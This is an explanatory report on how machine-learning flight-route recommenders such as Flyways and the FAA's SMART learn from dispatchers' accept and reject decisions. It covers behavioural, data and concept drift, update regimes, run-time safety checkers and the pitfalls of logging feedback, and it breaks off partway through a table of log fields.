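# Updating a route recommender from user feedback, and the safety risks when its behaviour drifts

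## How a flight-route recommender works and learns from its users

A route recommender is software that proposes a route, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects. Navigation apps such as Waze do this for drivers. Airline systems take in live data on weather, wind, air traffic and closed airspace, forecast conditions over the coming hours, and propose a flight path to a human planner. Newer systems use machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to past data instead of writing every rule for a good route by hand.

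The developer can use planners' decisions to accept or reject proposals to retrain the model. Retraining can improve the recommendations, but it can also change them in unintended ways, so that planners are no longer using the version a safety reviewer examined. This problem arises wherever software learns from its users. Flight routing is a good place to study it because a licensed person has to decide on every route, and a poor route at best wastes fuel.

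Air Space Intelligence built the two American systems most relevant here, Flyways and SMART. Airline staff use Flyways to plan their airline's flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, has used SMART since September 2026 to plan traffic across many airlines at once.

### What a dispatcher does

An airline dispatcher plans flights from an office on the ground. Brad Ward, a dispatcher at Alaska Airlines, described the job in the airline's *Alaska dispatchers and Silicon Valley are revolutionizing more efficient, sustainable ways to fly* as selecting the route, determining the fuel and working around the weather. Kahn (2021) reported in *Alaska Airlines pioneers A.I. to plan flight routes, saving fuel and time* that the FAA licenses dispatchers and that they share legal responsibility for an aircraft's safety with its pilots.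 The dispatcher has a legal duty to make the final decision on the flight plan, whatever the software proposes.

Dispatchers have little time to plan each flight. Before Flyways, Alaska had about 100 dispatchers in its Seattle operations centre, and each typically had about 20 flights to plan, according to the science journalist Karen Kwon in *Aerospace America*. For each flight they gathered wind and weather forecasts, military and other airspace restrictions, and sometimes turbulence reports from pilots who had flown the same route earlier that day. Kahn counted a dozen databases that they used. Pasha Saleh, an Alaska manager who championed Flyways, told Kwon that dispatchers flipped through 19 browser tabs.

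Under that load, dispatchers mostly picked from a short menu of "canned routes" worked out in advance, rather than building each route from scratch. A route is a string of waypoints, the fixed navigational points that mark out airways. In Saleh's example, a strong westerly wind might call for Seattle to Boston Route 1 and a southerly wind for Route 3. Canned routes are quick to use and familiar, but they don't account for where every other aircraft will be that day, which is more than a person can compute. Dispatchers also tended to choose a route about two hours before take-off and not revisit it.

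### One recommendation from start to finish

Suppose a flight is due to leave Seattle for New York while a storm sits over Minnesota, an example Alaska Airlines has used to explain the software.

The recommender takes in observed and forecast weather, winds at each altitude, closed airspace, airport congestion, and the flight plans of other aircraft. It uses these data to forecast weather and traffic along the route, because conditions when the aircraft arrives matter more than conditions now. For example, it needs to predict where a storm will be when the aircraft reaches Minnesota. Flyways also estimates where every other aircraft will probably be that day and how congested the route will be as a result.

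With the forecast in place the software generates candidate routes. Some may be canned routes. Others are new strings of waypoints, perhaps one that skirts the northern edge of the storm and joins a quieter stream of arrivals into New York. It then has to rank them. Neither Kahn nor Kwon gives the formula that Flyways uses, but a generic ranker adds up costs for each route *r* and puts the cheapest first:

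*cost(r) = a × fuel(r) + b × minutes(r) + c × expected delay(r)*

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* determine how the software trades fuel against time and delay. Separate rules remove any route that crosses forbidden airspace, however much fuel or time it would save. Flyways then alerts the dispatcher to a possible improvement, such as a small change of path that would catch a better wind and save seven minutes.

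The dispatcher then decides whether to accept the suggested route, and may have good reasons to refuse. The route may cross weather that is dangerous now but is forecast to clear before the aircraft arrives. A dispatcher who doesn't trust the forecast that far ahead will choose a longer route. Dispatchers also know that the FAA prefers certain routes and may reject a more efficient alternative. In Alaska's first trial, dispatchers accepted about a third of the suggestions.

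A record that the dispatcher clicked "accept" does not prove that the aircraft flew that route. The captain, who shares responsibility for the route, must also be satisfied with it, and the FAA reviews it. The plan may also change before departure, since Flyways can propose new routes several times in the last two hours. Once the aircraft is in the air, controllers can move it off its planned path to keep it apart from other aircraft.

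The stages of this chain learn from different evidence. The developer can check a forecast of where a storm will be at ten o'clock against where it actually was, whichever route the dispatcher chose. The ranking of routes has no such check. To learn from dispatchers, a developer could add a term to the cost formula for the predicted chance of refusal, and each refusal would then give the model evidence of what dispatchers will accept. What they will accept hopefully overlaps heavily with what is safe and efficient, but the two can differ.

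### Flyways and its users

Flyways began with three engineers, Phillip Buckendorf, Kris Dorosz and Lucas Kukielka, who came from a self-driving-car start-up and found that field crowded. In 2018 Saleh, who knew one of them, invited them to Alaska's operations centre, where they were surprised to find green-screen terminals and paper weather charts. They founded a company (then spelled Airspace Intelligence), spent two years developing the software among the dispatchers, and began a six-month trial in mid-2020. Alaska signed a multiyear licence starting in January 2021, and by July was extending the tool to all its flights in the 48 contiguous states.

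The product is a set of linked machine-learning modules. Some use supervised learning, which fits a model to historical examples. Others use reinforcement learning, which improves a model by trial and error, here inside a simulation. Buckendorf told Kahn that the modular design makes it fairly easy to show a dispatcher why a recommendation came up, which helps people to trust the advice and to see when they should not follow it. The software also looks for savings across the airline's fleet. A route that is slightly worse for one flight may rank first because it keeps two other flights out of a queue, so a dispatcher who looks only at the first flight may find the suggestion odd.

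Kwon gives the fullest account of how Flyways learns. Her account dates from around the end of 2022 or the start of 2023 (its newest figures run to September 2022), so it may not describe the current product. She says the software finds patterns that connect past inputs, such as weather and congestion, with the decisions dispatchers made on them. It also learns from whether dispatchers accept or reject its suggestions. When a dispatcher rejects one, the software prompts the dispatcher for the reason, such as the weather or a route that passes uncomfortably close to somewhere the aircraft should not be.

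Recording why a dispatcher rejected a route makes the record far more useful. A bare "no" to the Minnesota route could mean that the storm looked bad, that the FAA would have refused the plan, or that the dispatcher had 19 other flights waiting and chose the canned route. The first might call for a wider margin around storms, the second for a correction to the model of FAA preferences, and the third for no change to the routes.

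Kwon says the company has to filter out certain data points in training so that the software does not simply copy the dispatchers. A model that fitted past decisions perfectly would reproduce the canned routes and add nothing to what the airline already did. The filter also affects safety, but Kwon does not describe which data points the company removes or who decides. A refusal out of habit can look the same in a log as one out of well-founded caution. A filter that discards too many cautious refusals would push later versions towards bolder routes, and one that discards too few refusals would pull them back to the canned routes. The published accounts do not show whether either has happened with Flyways.

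Saleh told Kwon that the model was "just getting better and better", which implies that it changed in service. But in these accounts, neither he nor Buckendorf says how often it changed, or whether anyone approved each new version before dispatchers saw it. It is also unclear how much one customer's data affects another's routes. Buckendorf told Kahn in 2021 that routing should improve for every airline as more of them joined, because the system would have more data to learn from. If the company pooled its training data this way, a habit among dispatchers in Seattle could affect the routes a dispatcher elsewhere sees.

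That possibility matters more now than it did then. Delta Air Lines, United Airlines, the US Army and the US Air Force have since become customers, according to WLRN's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, a 2026 NPR report. In the report, Flyways offers options and dispatchers in Seattle still choose the route themselves. The report does not discuss retraining, so this section relies on Kwon's older account for that.

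### SMART

The FAA's system, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), applies similar ideas to air traffic across the whole country. The Air Current reported that Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence competed for the work. The FAA announced the winner on 22 June 2026 in the release FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). The 12-year contract is worth about $875 million and covers two products. Flow Management Data and Services will become the core technical system of the FAA's Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which balances demand for airspace against capacity for up to 50,000 flights a day. SMART is an enhancement within it that coordinates schedules and flight paths before takeoff.

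SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty. It uses them to forecast, hours to weeks ahead, where demand will exceed capacity, and recommends changing departure times or routes. In *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, Davis describes the technique as predictive AI and machine learning, as opposed to the generative AI behind chatbots.

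FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington then review the recommendation and send it to the Command Center. The Command Center forwards it to the facilities that control the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act, as Pope (2026) explains in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said in October that the agency would also use the platform to give airlines recommendations on their own schedules, according to CAPA's *FAA Administrator* (2026).

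This chain makes users' responses harder to interpret than a single dispatcher's clicks, which matters to anyone who might want to retrain SMART on them. If the specialists in Washington hold back a proposal, the local manager, who knows that airspace best, never sees it, so the log doesn't include the manager's judgment. A refusal further down the chain may reflect a staffing problem that afternoon and have little to do with the route.

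Limited operations began on 21 September 2026 with flights at the three large airports around Washington: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the demonstration, "We slow roll this" (FedScoop, *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*). On 10 November, after 180 reroutes in the Washington area, the FAA announced the expansion to all 22 of its en route centres, which handle high-altitude traffic. It went ahead despite objections from more than two dozen lawmakers (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

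### New data or a new model

The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* says that the system "continuously updates forecasts" and planning recommendations as conditions change through the day. This is a much weaker claim than that SMART learns continuously, though readers could easily confuse the two.

We can treat the recommender as a function, *route = f(x, θ)*, where *x* is the current weather, traffic and restrictions, and *θ* is the model's internal numbers, which are set by training. At 09:00 a storm is over Minnesota and the function returns a northern route. By 09:30 the storm has moved north and the function returns a southern one. The route changed because *x* changed, while *θ* stayed the same. A **data refresh** like this feeds new weather or traffic data into an unchanged model. Every navigation app with live traffic does this, but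 the model doesn't learn from it, however often it happens.

A **model update** changes *θ*, or the program around it, and can alter the answer to the same input. Developers usually update a model by retraining it. Suppose the developer adds last month's refusals to the training data, refits the model and installs the result. When someone reruns the stored 09:00 inputs from the day of the Minnesota storm, the updated model recommends the southern route, a change the weather can't explain because the inputs are the same.

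This replay is the practical test for telling the two apart, but it can miss changes made outside the routing model. Recommenders are chains of modules, some of which may belong to other suppliers. If a weather service changes its forecasting method, the routing model receives different inputs for the same weather and may recommend a different route, even though its own *θ* has not changed. Replaying the stored forecast would not reveal this. Only a replay from the raw observations would, so engineers need to store those too.

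**Online learning** is a model update without a separate release. The model changes during operation, after each response or small batch of responses, typically by a small step:

*new θ = old θ − η × g*

where *g* is the direction in which the model's error on the latest response grows fastest, and *η* is a small number that sets the length of the step. A dispatcher in Seattle refuses a route near a thunderstorm at 14:05, and at 14:06 a colleague's flight gets a slightly different recommendation because of it. No one has had a chance to test the 14:06 model, which existed for perhaps a minute.

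Kwon's account of Flyways implies model updates but is too general to show whether they came as separate releases or through online learning. For SMART, the FAA has documented only the data refresh. None of the fact sheet, the June contract announcement, or Pope and Ryan's reports on the national expansion mentions retraining on accepted or overridden advice. This is weak evidence that SMART does not learn from its users, since press releases rarely cover such details. The program will presumably change either way, since the FAA has said, according to FedScoop, that it will add further functions as it tests the platform. It is unclear whether the responses of specialists and local managers influence any of those changes.

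### Three kinds of drift

Engineers use the word "drift" for several gradual changes that call for different remedies.

**Behavioural drift** is change over time in what the system recommends for the same situation. In a hypothetical example, the software kept aircraft 40 miles from a certain kind of storm last spring, but keeps them only 25 miles away this spring, with identical weather and traffic. Each update may have reduced the distance by a mile or two, too little for any dispatcher to notice.

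**Data drift** is a change in the situations the system has to handle. For example, when an airline that has mostly flown along the West Coast adds Florida, the model has to recommend routes for summer thunderstorms every afternoon instead of a few times a year. The right response to a given storm hasn't changed, but the model has learned from few examples of them.

**Concept drift** is a change in which route is best for a given situation. Suppose a control centre has granted a shortcut on weekday afternoons for years, then stops because it is short of staff. If none of the recommender's data feeds include this change, the inputs on a Tuesday look the same as they did on a Tuesday last year, but the best route is now the longer one. If a feed had included staffing figures, the same event would have shown up as data drift, so the boundary between the two depends partly on what the system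 can measure.

The three can occur separately. A model that is never updated shows no behavioural drift on the same inputs, yet concept drift can make it steadily worse. A model that has adapted properly to the lost shortcut must show behavioural drift, because last year's answer is now wrong. Behavioural drift alone therefore does not prove a fault, but it is a reason to investigate the cause. One troubling cause is the model being trained on its own earlier recommendations.

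### An invented airline

Neither the airlines nor the FAA has published the figures needed to work through these problems, so this report uses an invented airline. Its recommender makes 1,000 recommendations a day. Dispatchers accept 30% of them, and the developer retrains the model every week on their responses. The volume would suit a carrier somewhat smaller than Alaska, which operates roughly 1,500 flights a day, and the acceptance rate is close to that of Alaska's trial. The weekly schedule is an assumption, not a description of Flyways.

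The airline's dispatchers accept 2,100 recommendations a week and change or reject 4,900. If each recommendation is for a separate flight and each dispatcher handles 20 flights a day, the work fills 50 desks, and the decisions made at each desk make up 2% of the new training data. The airline puts about 52 model versions into service a year. An update that changes 1% of recommendations affects 10 a day, or 70 before the next version replaces it.

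Seven days is also a short time in which to find a rare fault. Suppose each recommendation a version makes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. The version makes 7,000 recommendations before the airline replaces it, so the chance that the fault never appears is 0.9999 to the power of 7,000, or just under 50%. About half the time, the airline would replace the faulty version without having seen it fail, and would not know whether the next version had inherited the fault.

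## Deciding what the model may learn and how often it may change

If a faulty version can be deployed and replaced without anyone seeing it fail, the developer has to decide in advance which faults matter most. Safety engineers do this with a hazard analysis. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that can lead to harm, and risk as the severity of a mishap combined with its probability. It treats learning after deployment as a form of internal drift, so the hazard analysis should list model updates as possible causes, along with physical faults such as a worn sensor.

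A route recommender is an advisory system, so it can cause harm only if people act on its advice. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, the dispatcher misses one unsafe proposal in ten, and the captain misses one in ten of those. If the two people err independently, one recommendation in 100,000 becomes an unsafe flight plan. The invented airline handles 1,000 recommendations a day, so this would happen once every 100 days. But the captain often looks at the same forecast that misled the dispatcher. If the captain misses half of what the dispatcher missed, it would happen once every 20 days. So for each hazard, it matters who could catch the error and whether they rely on the same information as the software.

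### Five hazards

Of the hazards, too little fuel has the clearest rule. A US domestic airline flight must carry enough to reach its destination, continue to the most distant alternate airport if the weather calls for one, and then fly for another 45 minutes. An update can erode this margin even if the rule stays the same. For example, if the developer retrains the model on a calm spring when flights into New York rarely had to wait, the new version could predict delays that are too short for June, and the fuel plan would then include too little fuel. The dispatcher and the captain both check the fuel, but they will miss the shortfall if they use the same predicted times, or if the dispatcher accepts a late route change without recalculating the fuel. The crew can still see the fuel running down in flight, but by then they may have to divert.

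A series of updates that each trim a mile or two could leave routes too close to storms, like the slide from 40 miles to 25 described earlier. Dispatchers can see the gap on a weather map, but they can easily miss a slow change because they naturally compare new routes with last week's, which looked much the same. Pilots have radar, but it helps only at a late stage, and heavy rain near the aircraft can hide a second storm behind it.

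Routes through closed or dangerous airspace face more checks. The software should remove them, the dispatcher knows the usual restrictions, the FAA reviews the plan, and controllers watch the flight. A drifting model could still recommend such a route if it learned from past traffic that a military area is usually empty on Fridays and treated it as open. Any of these checks could stop that route if the closure is listed, but they all fail when the danger isn't. In July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 at 33,000 feet over eastern Ukraine, where the authorities had closed the airspace only up to 32,000 feet.

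A recommender can overfill a sector, the block of airspace that one team of controllers handles, even when each route is sensible on its own. If an update makes it favour the gap north of a storm, it will favour that gap for every flight heading that way. No single dispatcher can see the resulting surge. The FAA's Command Center can, and SMART is designed to forecast it, but both may detect it too late if dispatchers at several airlines accept similar routes within a few minutes. Flyways and SMART come from the same company, so a forecasting error common to both could also make SMART miss the surge, though it is unclear how much the two products share.

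Excess dispatcher workload can weaken the other safety checks, because dispatchers are the main defence against thin fuel margins and nearby storms. Each desk at the invented airline gets 20 recommendations a day. At three minutes each, judging them takes an hour, and an update that doubled their number would make it two. Dispatchers would notice the increase, and a supervisor could count the recommendations. On a stormy afternoon, though, dispatchers may cope by accepting or refusing recommendations without reading them, and those clicks would look ordinary in the log.

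### The case for updating

An update could cause any of these hazards, but even a good model can become unsafe if it is not updated as the world changes. A death on a road in North Carolina shows how serious the consequences can be, although the outdated part in that case was a map, not a learned model.

Philip Paxson drowned on 30 September 2022 when his Jeep went into Snow Creek in Hickory. Schoenbaum (2023) reported for the Associated Press that he was driving home from his daughter's ninth birthday party through an unfamiliar neighbourhood, and that Google Maps allegedly directed him across a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. His widow sued Google and the owners of the private road for negligence on 19 September 2023, according to her lawyers' press release (Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky, *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners*, 2023).

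The suit alleges that a Hickory resident reported the missing bridge through Google's "Suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 and again that November. It claims that Google acknowledged both reports as under review but left the route in place. The suit also faults Google for not noticing from its own traffic data that nobody had driven across the bridge since 2013. WCNC Charlotte compared screenshots and found that MapQuest showed a break in the road where Google Maps did not. Google Maps kept sending traffic over the missing bridge until days after the filing, according to an SFGATE report that Hiru News reposted.

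None of these sources records a judgment or settlement, so this report treats the claims against Google as allegations. Techdirt's *Can Google Be Held Liable For Man Who Died Following Google Maps* (2023) argued that Google should have responded better to reports about the bridge, but doubted that its conduct amounted to negligence. The article also points out that someone should have blocked off the bridge, and the suit blames the road's owners for not doing so.

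More frequent retraining would probably not have saved Paxson. A missing bridge is a single fact about the road network, which a data refresh can correct. Retraining is a slow and unreliable way to teach a model one fact. If the air-traffic shortcut in the earlier example were withdrawn midway between two weekly updates, affecting five flights a day at the invented airline, the next version would train on about 18 examples of the change among 7,000 new responses. The model might need several more weeks to learn the change, while a person could enter the closure in a few minutes.

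Acting on every report immediately would bring other problems, since users make mistakes and some would report a false road closure as a prank. But closing a sound bridge for a day only forces drivers to take a detour, while leaving a collapsed one open can kill people. A developer can therefore reasonably make a cautious change quickly and review it afterwards, but require evidence before any change that makes the recommender less cautious. This rule needs more care when applied to air routes, because closing one block of airspace pushes its traffic into the next.

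### Four update regimes

The developer can supply facts such as closures as data at any hour. Patterns that the model has to learn from many examples, such as how long arrivals wait or which routes dispatchers refuse, require updating the model, and the developer has to choose how often to do that. The table compares four regimes at the invented airline. It assumes that a frozen model stays in service for a year, updates with human sign-off happen every three months, and automatic retraining happens every week.

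| Regime | Speed of adaptation | Evidence per version | Ease of reversal | Exposure to bad data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with live data | Minutes for weather and traffic; never for new patterns | 365,000 recommendations | No update to undo | Faulty live feeds only |
| Scheduled retraining with human sign-off | Up to three months, plus review | About 91,000 recommendations | Reinstall the previous version | Reviewers can inspect each batch before training |
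| Automatic retraining with test gates | About a week | 7,000 recommendations | Reinstall the previous version and halt retraining | Any fault the gates don't measure gets through |
| Online learning | Minutes | As little as one response | Find a sound version among thousands | Each response can take effect at once |

We can interpret the evidence column using a rule of thumb from statistics. If a version makes *n* recommendations and none is dangerous, we can be about 95% confident that its rate of dangerous recommendations is below 3/*n*. That limit is roughly 1 in 120,000 for the frozen model, 1 in 30,000 for the quarterly one and 1 in 2,300 for the weekly one. For an online model after a single response, the formula gives no useful limit. Even the limits based on more evidence are optimistic, because they assume that someone would notice every dangerous route and that the coming months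 will resemble the past ones. A version that has served only in winter, for example, has not been tested in summer storms. Evidence from earlier versions can help, but only where the update did not change the model's behaviour.

The table doesn't show that slower schedules can make each update harder to review. A quarterly update uses 91,000 responses, so it may change many recommendations at once, and the reviewer has to make sense of all of them. Weekly updates are smaller, but a person who signs off 52 a year may well start approving them by habit. Automatic gates avoid that problem, but they check only what the developer thought to measure, and an update can damage more than accuracy. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, lists "control of dynamics" as a risk area under both fairness and transparency.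 In routing, an updated model might rank routes as well as before but give misleading explanations to the dispatchers who rely on them.

Reversing an update is easy only if the developer has kept what is needed to do it. Kapusta and colleagues call for careful configuration control, which here means recording exactly which model, training data and settings were in service at any time. If retraining is automatic, restoring last week's model isn't enough, because any bad data left in the training set will probably bring the fault back in the next run. A rollback also comes too late for aircraft that have already taken off on a faulty recommendation.

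A recommender that learns online might also explore, showing dispatchers bolder routes to find out whether they accept them. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of AI systems that plan and act with tools, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that learning only from logged data avoids the physical risks of live exploration. However, a model trained this way may behave unpredictably when conditions differ even slightly from those in the log. Online learning doesn't require exploration, but it would still leave no time to screen out careless or malicious responses.

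Online learning would also add little to a flight recommender. Live data already cover the weather, which changes by the minute, and dispatchers' preferences and the FAA's habits change only over weeks or months. Online learning would help most with sudden changes that no feed captures, such as controllers starting to refuse a shortcut, but a person could handle those faster and more predictably by entering a temporary closure. Aviation regulators have also been warier of models that learn in service than of models that stay fixed between releases.

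A sensible arrangement would set different update rules for different modules. Automatic retraining with gates is reasonable for the forecasting modules, because their predictions can be checked against the actual weather, as long as the gates test the routes that the whole chain produces. The module that ranks routes learns partly from dispatchers' approval, so a person should sign off on each update to it before release. No published account shows whether Air Space Intelligence divides its updates this way.

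### Limits that learning cannot move

Some things the model should not learn at all. Suppose the developer discourages close passes by adding a penalty to the cost formula from the previous section:

*total cost(r) = cost(r) + d × storm exposure(r)*

A large enough saving in fuel can outweigh the penalty. If training also sets *d*, it can shrink *d* after a season in which dispatchers accept close passes. With a **fixed limit**, the software instead chooses the best-scoring route from a set *S* of routes that satisfy the fuel, airspace and weather rules, and the model's learned numbers *θ* do not affect which routes are in *S*. Retraining can then reorder the permitted routes but cannot add a forbidden one. A separate checker enforces the limits, and it should be simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. Qi and colleagues list constraint checkers of this kind, with a way to roll back,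 among the safeguards for AI agents.

The idea comes from the **Simplex architecture**, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade complicated control software without risking the machine. A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simple controller that performs modestly but can be verified, and a decision module that switches between them. At each step, the decision module predicts the state that the complex controller's next command would put the machine in. If the simple controller could still keep the machine within its safety limits from that state, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

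The system has to switch controllers before the machine reaches a safety limit, because at the limit it may be too late to recover. Safety then depends on the simple controller, the decision module and the calculation of *R*. Engineers can replace the complex controller as often as they like without proving it safe each time, so the design appeals to anyone who wants to keep retraining a model.

The standards body ASTM International adapted this approach for aviation in ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 for drones and widened in 2021 to aircraft systems in general. Engineers call the approach **run-time assurance** because the protection operates while the system is running. The standard describes a complex function, an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions. It covers the behaviour of aircraft, so applying it to office planning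 software is an analogy, not a claim of compliance. The parts carry over fairly well, with the recommender as the complex function and the checker as the safety monitor. Recovery means offering another route that passes the check, or no route.

### One route through the checker

In the earlier example of the flight from Seattle to New York with a storm over Minnesota, the updated recommender ranks route A first. Route A passes close to the northern edge of the storm and takes five hours. Route B stays farther from the storm and takes nine minutes longer. All the figures are invented except the 45-minute reserve and the 20-mile limit, which follows FAA advice on severe thunderstorms.

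The checker first examines its inputs, and it stops if the forecast is older than the airline's limit of 30 minutes. This forecast is 12 minutes old, so the check can proceed.

The next check is fuel. The aircraft burns 2.4 tonnes an hour, so route A needs 12.0 tonnes to reach New York, 1.2 tonnes for the half-hour flight to the alternate airport and 1.8 tonnes for the reserve, a total of 15.0 tonnes. The plan has 15.6 tonnes on board, so route A passes.

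The checker works out when and at what altitude the aircraft will cross each block of airspace and compares these with the list of closures. One military area on the route closes 20 minutes after the aircraft leaves it, so route A passes again.

The storm check uses the storm's outline as forecast for the time the aircraft passes. Route A comes within 16 miles of the storm's forecast edge, so the checker blocks it and records the reason, however highly the model ranks it.

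Route B goes through the same steps. Its extra nine minutes burn another 0.36 tonnes of fuel, which raises the requirement to 15.36 tonnes and leaves 0.24 tonnes spare, enough for six minutes of flying. It clears the military area by 11 minutes and the storm by 28 miles. The dispatcher sees route B and can still refuse it.

A check closer to Simplex would also test whether the crew could recover if something went wrong. Route B is legal as planned, but if the storm grew northwards and forced a ten-minute detour, the aircraft would burn 0.4 tonnes more fuel and use 0.16 tonnes of its reserve. The checker could require the extra fuel before showing the route.

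If route B had failed too, the software could have tried the airline's canned routes, which would need the same checks because a familiar route can run through a storm. If none passed, it would show no recommendation and the dispatcher would plan the flight by hand. This fallback is less urgent than the one in Simplex, where the simple controller must take over at once in the air. But the checker is most likely to block routes on the days when dispatchers have the least time to replace them.

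### What the checker misses

Routes that are each legal can together cause congestion. Suppose a sector can handle 15 aircraft in a quarter of an hour and expects 11. The recommender proposes routing eight more flights through it. The checker tests each proposal separately against the expected 11, counts 12 aircraft each time, and passes all eight. If every dispatcher accepts, the sector will have 19 aircraft, four more than it can handle.

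The sector overflows if five or more of the eight dispatchers accept, so the risk depends on how popular the recommendations are. At the invented airline's acceptance rate of 30%, the chance is about 6% if the dispatchers decide independently. If later updates make the recommendations more popular and the rate rises to 60%, the chance is about 59%, although the routes themselves haven't changed. The assumption of independence is probably too optimistic, because on a stormy day dispatchers face the same weather and tend to agree. The checker could keep a running total of pending proposals and stop at four. It would then hold back some routes needlessly, since most dispatchers refuse, and it still couldn't account for upcoming proposals from other airlines' software. Only a body that sees all the traffic, such as the FAA's Command Center, can enforce that limit properly.

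The checker also depends on its data. A checker that used the same map as Google's route planner would have passed the road across Snow Creek, because that map still showed the bridge. A second source helps, as MapQuest's map would have in this case. If two sources disagree, that is a good reason to hold the route until a person has looked at it. The limits can also go out of date, so the airline should be able to change them, but through a separate approval that retraining cannot trigger.

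Drift inside the limits is harder to deal with. If successive updates cut the distance that routes keep from a storm from 40 miles to 25, the routes pass a 20-mile check after every update, but the safety margin shrinks. If the storm is then 15 miles closer than forecast, an aircraft that planned to pass at 40 miles still has 25, while one that planned to pass at 25 has only 10. A model rewarded for shorter routes will tend to move towards whatever limit the airline sets, and the checker does nothing to reverse this. Whether the model moves towards the limit or away from it depends largely on what the developer trains it to learn from dispatchers' responses.

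## Turning accepted and rejected routes into training data

Collecting dispatchers' responses as training data takes little extra work, because dispatchers have to make these decisions anyway. But they accept and refuse routes for many reasons, some of which have little to do with the route. Air Space Intelligence has not published a breakdown of these reasons for Flyways. The best evidence comes from Dynamic Weather Routes, a NASA system that American Airlines began testing in Fort Worth, Texas, in July 2012. It searched for shorter routes around storms for aircraft already in the air and alerted airline staff when a change could save about five minutes or more.

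### What a click reveals

Evans, Lee and Sridhar report in *Predicting the Operational Acceptance of Airborne Flight Reroute Requests using Data Mining* that dispatchers never reviewed 78% of NASA's route suggestions, partly because they were busy and partly because nobody watched the tool all the time. Dispatchers accepted 65% of the suggestions they reviewed, and 40% of those accepted were followed by a time-saving route change within 30 minutes. So out of 1,000 suggestions, dispatchers reviewed 220 and accepted 143, and about 57 were followed by such a change. Evans and colleagues estimate that controllers refused as many as 38% of the routes that dispatchers had accepted.

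Counting unread suggestions as refusals would make the routes look much worse than they are. In the first three months of the trial reported in *Operational Evaluation of Dynamic Weather Routes at American Airlines* (McNally, Sheth and colleagues, 2013), the system proposed routes for 637 flights, and staff evaluated 156 and accepted 71. They accepted about 45% of the routes they evaluated, but only 11% of all the routes proposed. It is better to record unread suggestions as missing data. Even then, dispatchers probably skip the most suggestions on stormy afternoons, so the remaining data will come mostly from easier days.

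The wording of the buttons matters too. NASA's system had a "reject" button and a "cancel" button, and "cancel" meant that the route was unacceptable now but might be acceptable later. *Dynamic Weather Routes* (McNally, 2013) reports that by November 2013 staff had evaluated routes for 1,361 flights, accepting 808, rejecting 104 and cancelling 449. With a plain yes-or-no choice, the log would have shown 553 refusals, about four in five of them for routes that might have been acceptable later.

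The main reasons for rejection in that trial were streams of arriving aircraft, nearby weather, standard reroutes and congestion. These are all useful to a developer, but other refusals have more to do with the software. In a later trial, American's dispatchers could choose flight plans that avoided contrails, the ice clouds that aircraft leave behind. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (2026) reports that some dispatchers rejected these plans because of turbulence, a safety reason, while others disliked climbing and descending in mid-flight, although it is safe. Many refused plans near the organised tracks across the North Atlantic because a screen feature that normally helped them follow the tracks was unavailable for contrail flights. A model trained on the refusals without the reasons would learn to avoid those routes because of a missing feature.

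Acceptance is just as ambiguous. A dispatcher may accept a route because it is good, because they trust the software, or because they are in a hurry. In NASA's trial, only three of 83 accepted routes led into a congested sector within 30 minutes, which McNally and colleagues took as a sign that staff had considered congestion. But the trial's rules banned requests for such routes, so staff may have been following the rule.

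The acceptance rate also rose, from 45% in the first three months to 59% by November 2013 and 65% in later figures from Evans and colleagues. Better suggestions could explain the rise, but so could users' growing familiarity with the system. Kahn reported that Alaska Airlines expected its dispatchers to accept more of Flyways' routes as they got used to the software.

Sometimes the developer has to decide what counts as acceptance. In the 2014 data that Evans and colleagues used, controllers issued about 25% of the dispatcher-accepted NASA routes unchanged, modified about 58% and issued no route change for the other 17%. The controllers' refusal rate is therefore 17% if modified routes count as accepted and 75% if they count as refused. Evans and colleagues counted them as refused because modifying a route is work for the controller, but noted that an airline might prefer to count them as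 accepted, since the flight still saved time. Both rates rest on the assumption that all the routes dispatchers accepted reached the pilot and then the controller, but nobody recorded whether they did.

A model trained on controllers' responses would also tend to favour familiar routes. Evans and Lee, in *Predicting the Operational Acceptance of Route Advisories*, found that 97% of the routes controllers accepted also appeared in ordinary traffic records, compared with 69% of those they refused. This preference is reasonable, because familiar routes usually comply with agreements between control centres. But a recommender that learned it too strongly would go back to recommending the canned routes.

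NASA had a related problem when it tried to score reroutes for departures from Dallas/Fort Worth. Airlines submitted only 107 of 927 candidates to air traffic control in 2022 and 2023. Youlton, Amblard and Coupe, in *Quality of Candidate Flights and Submission Prediction in Collaborative Digital Departure Reroute*, treated submission as a sign of quality because they had "no objective truth" to score the candidates against. Their best-fitting formula rewarded minutes saved at the runway but penalised minutes saved at the arrival gate. The two savings are probably correlated, which could explain the penalty, since airlines presumably don't dislike arriving early. Staff may also have refused some time-saving routes because of storms farther along, which the tool did not take into account.

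The formula fitted the training data well but later data poorly. The team's best model for predicting submissions was correct for about 88% of the later candidates, while always predicting "not submitted" would have been correct for about 89%.

### What each log entry needs

The developer can avoid some of these problems by recording more than the click. The table shows a possible entry for the Seattle to New York flight.

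| Field | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Raw weather observations, forecasts, traffic and closures at 14:05 | Engineers can't replay the decision |
| Options shown | Routes B and C and a canned route | Nobody knows what the dispatcher turned down |
| Order on screen | B first, then the canned route, then C | A route may look popular only because it came first |
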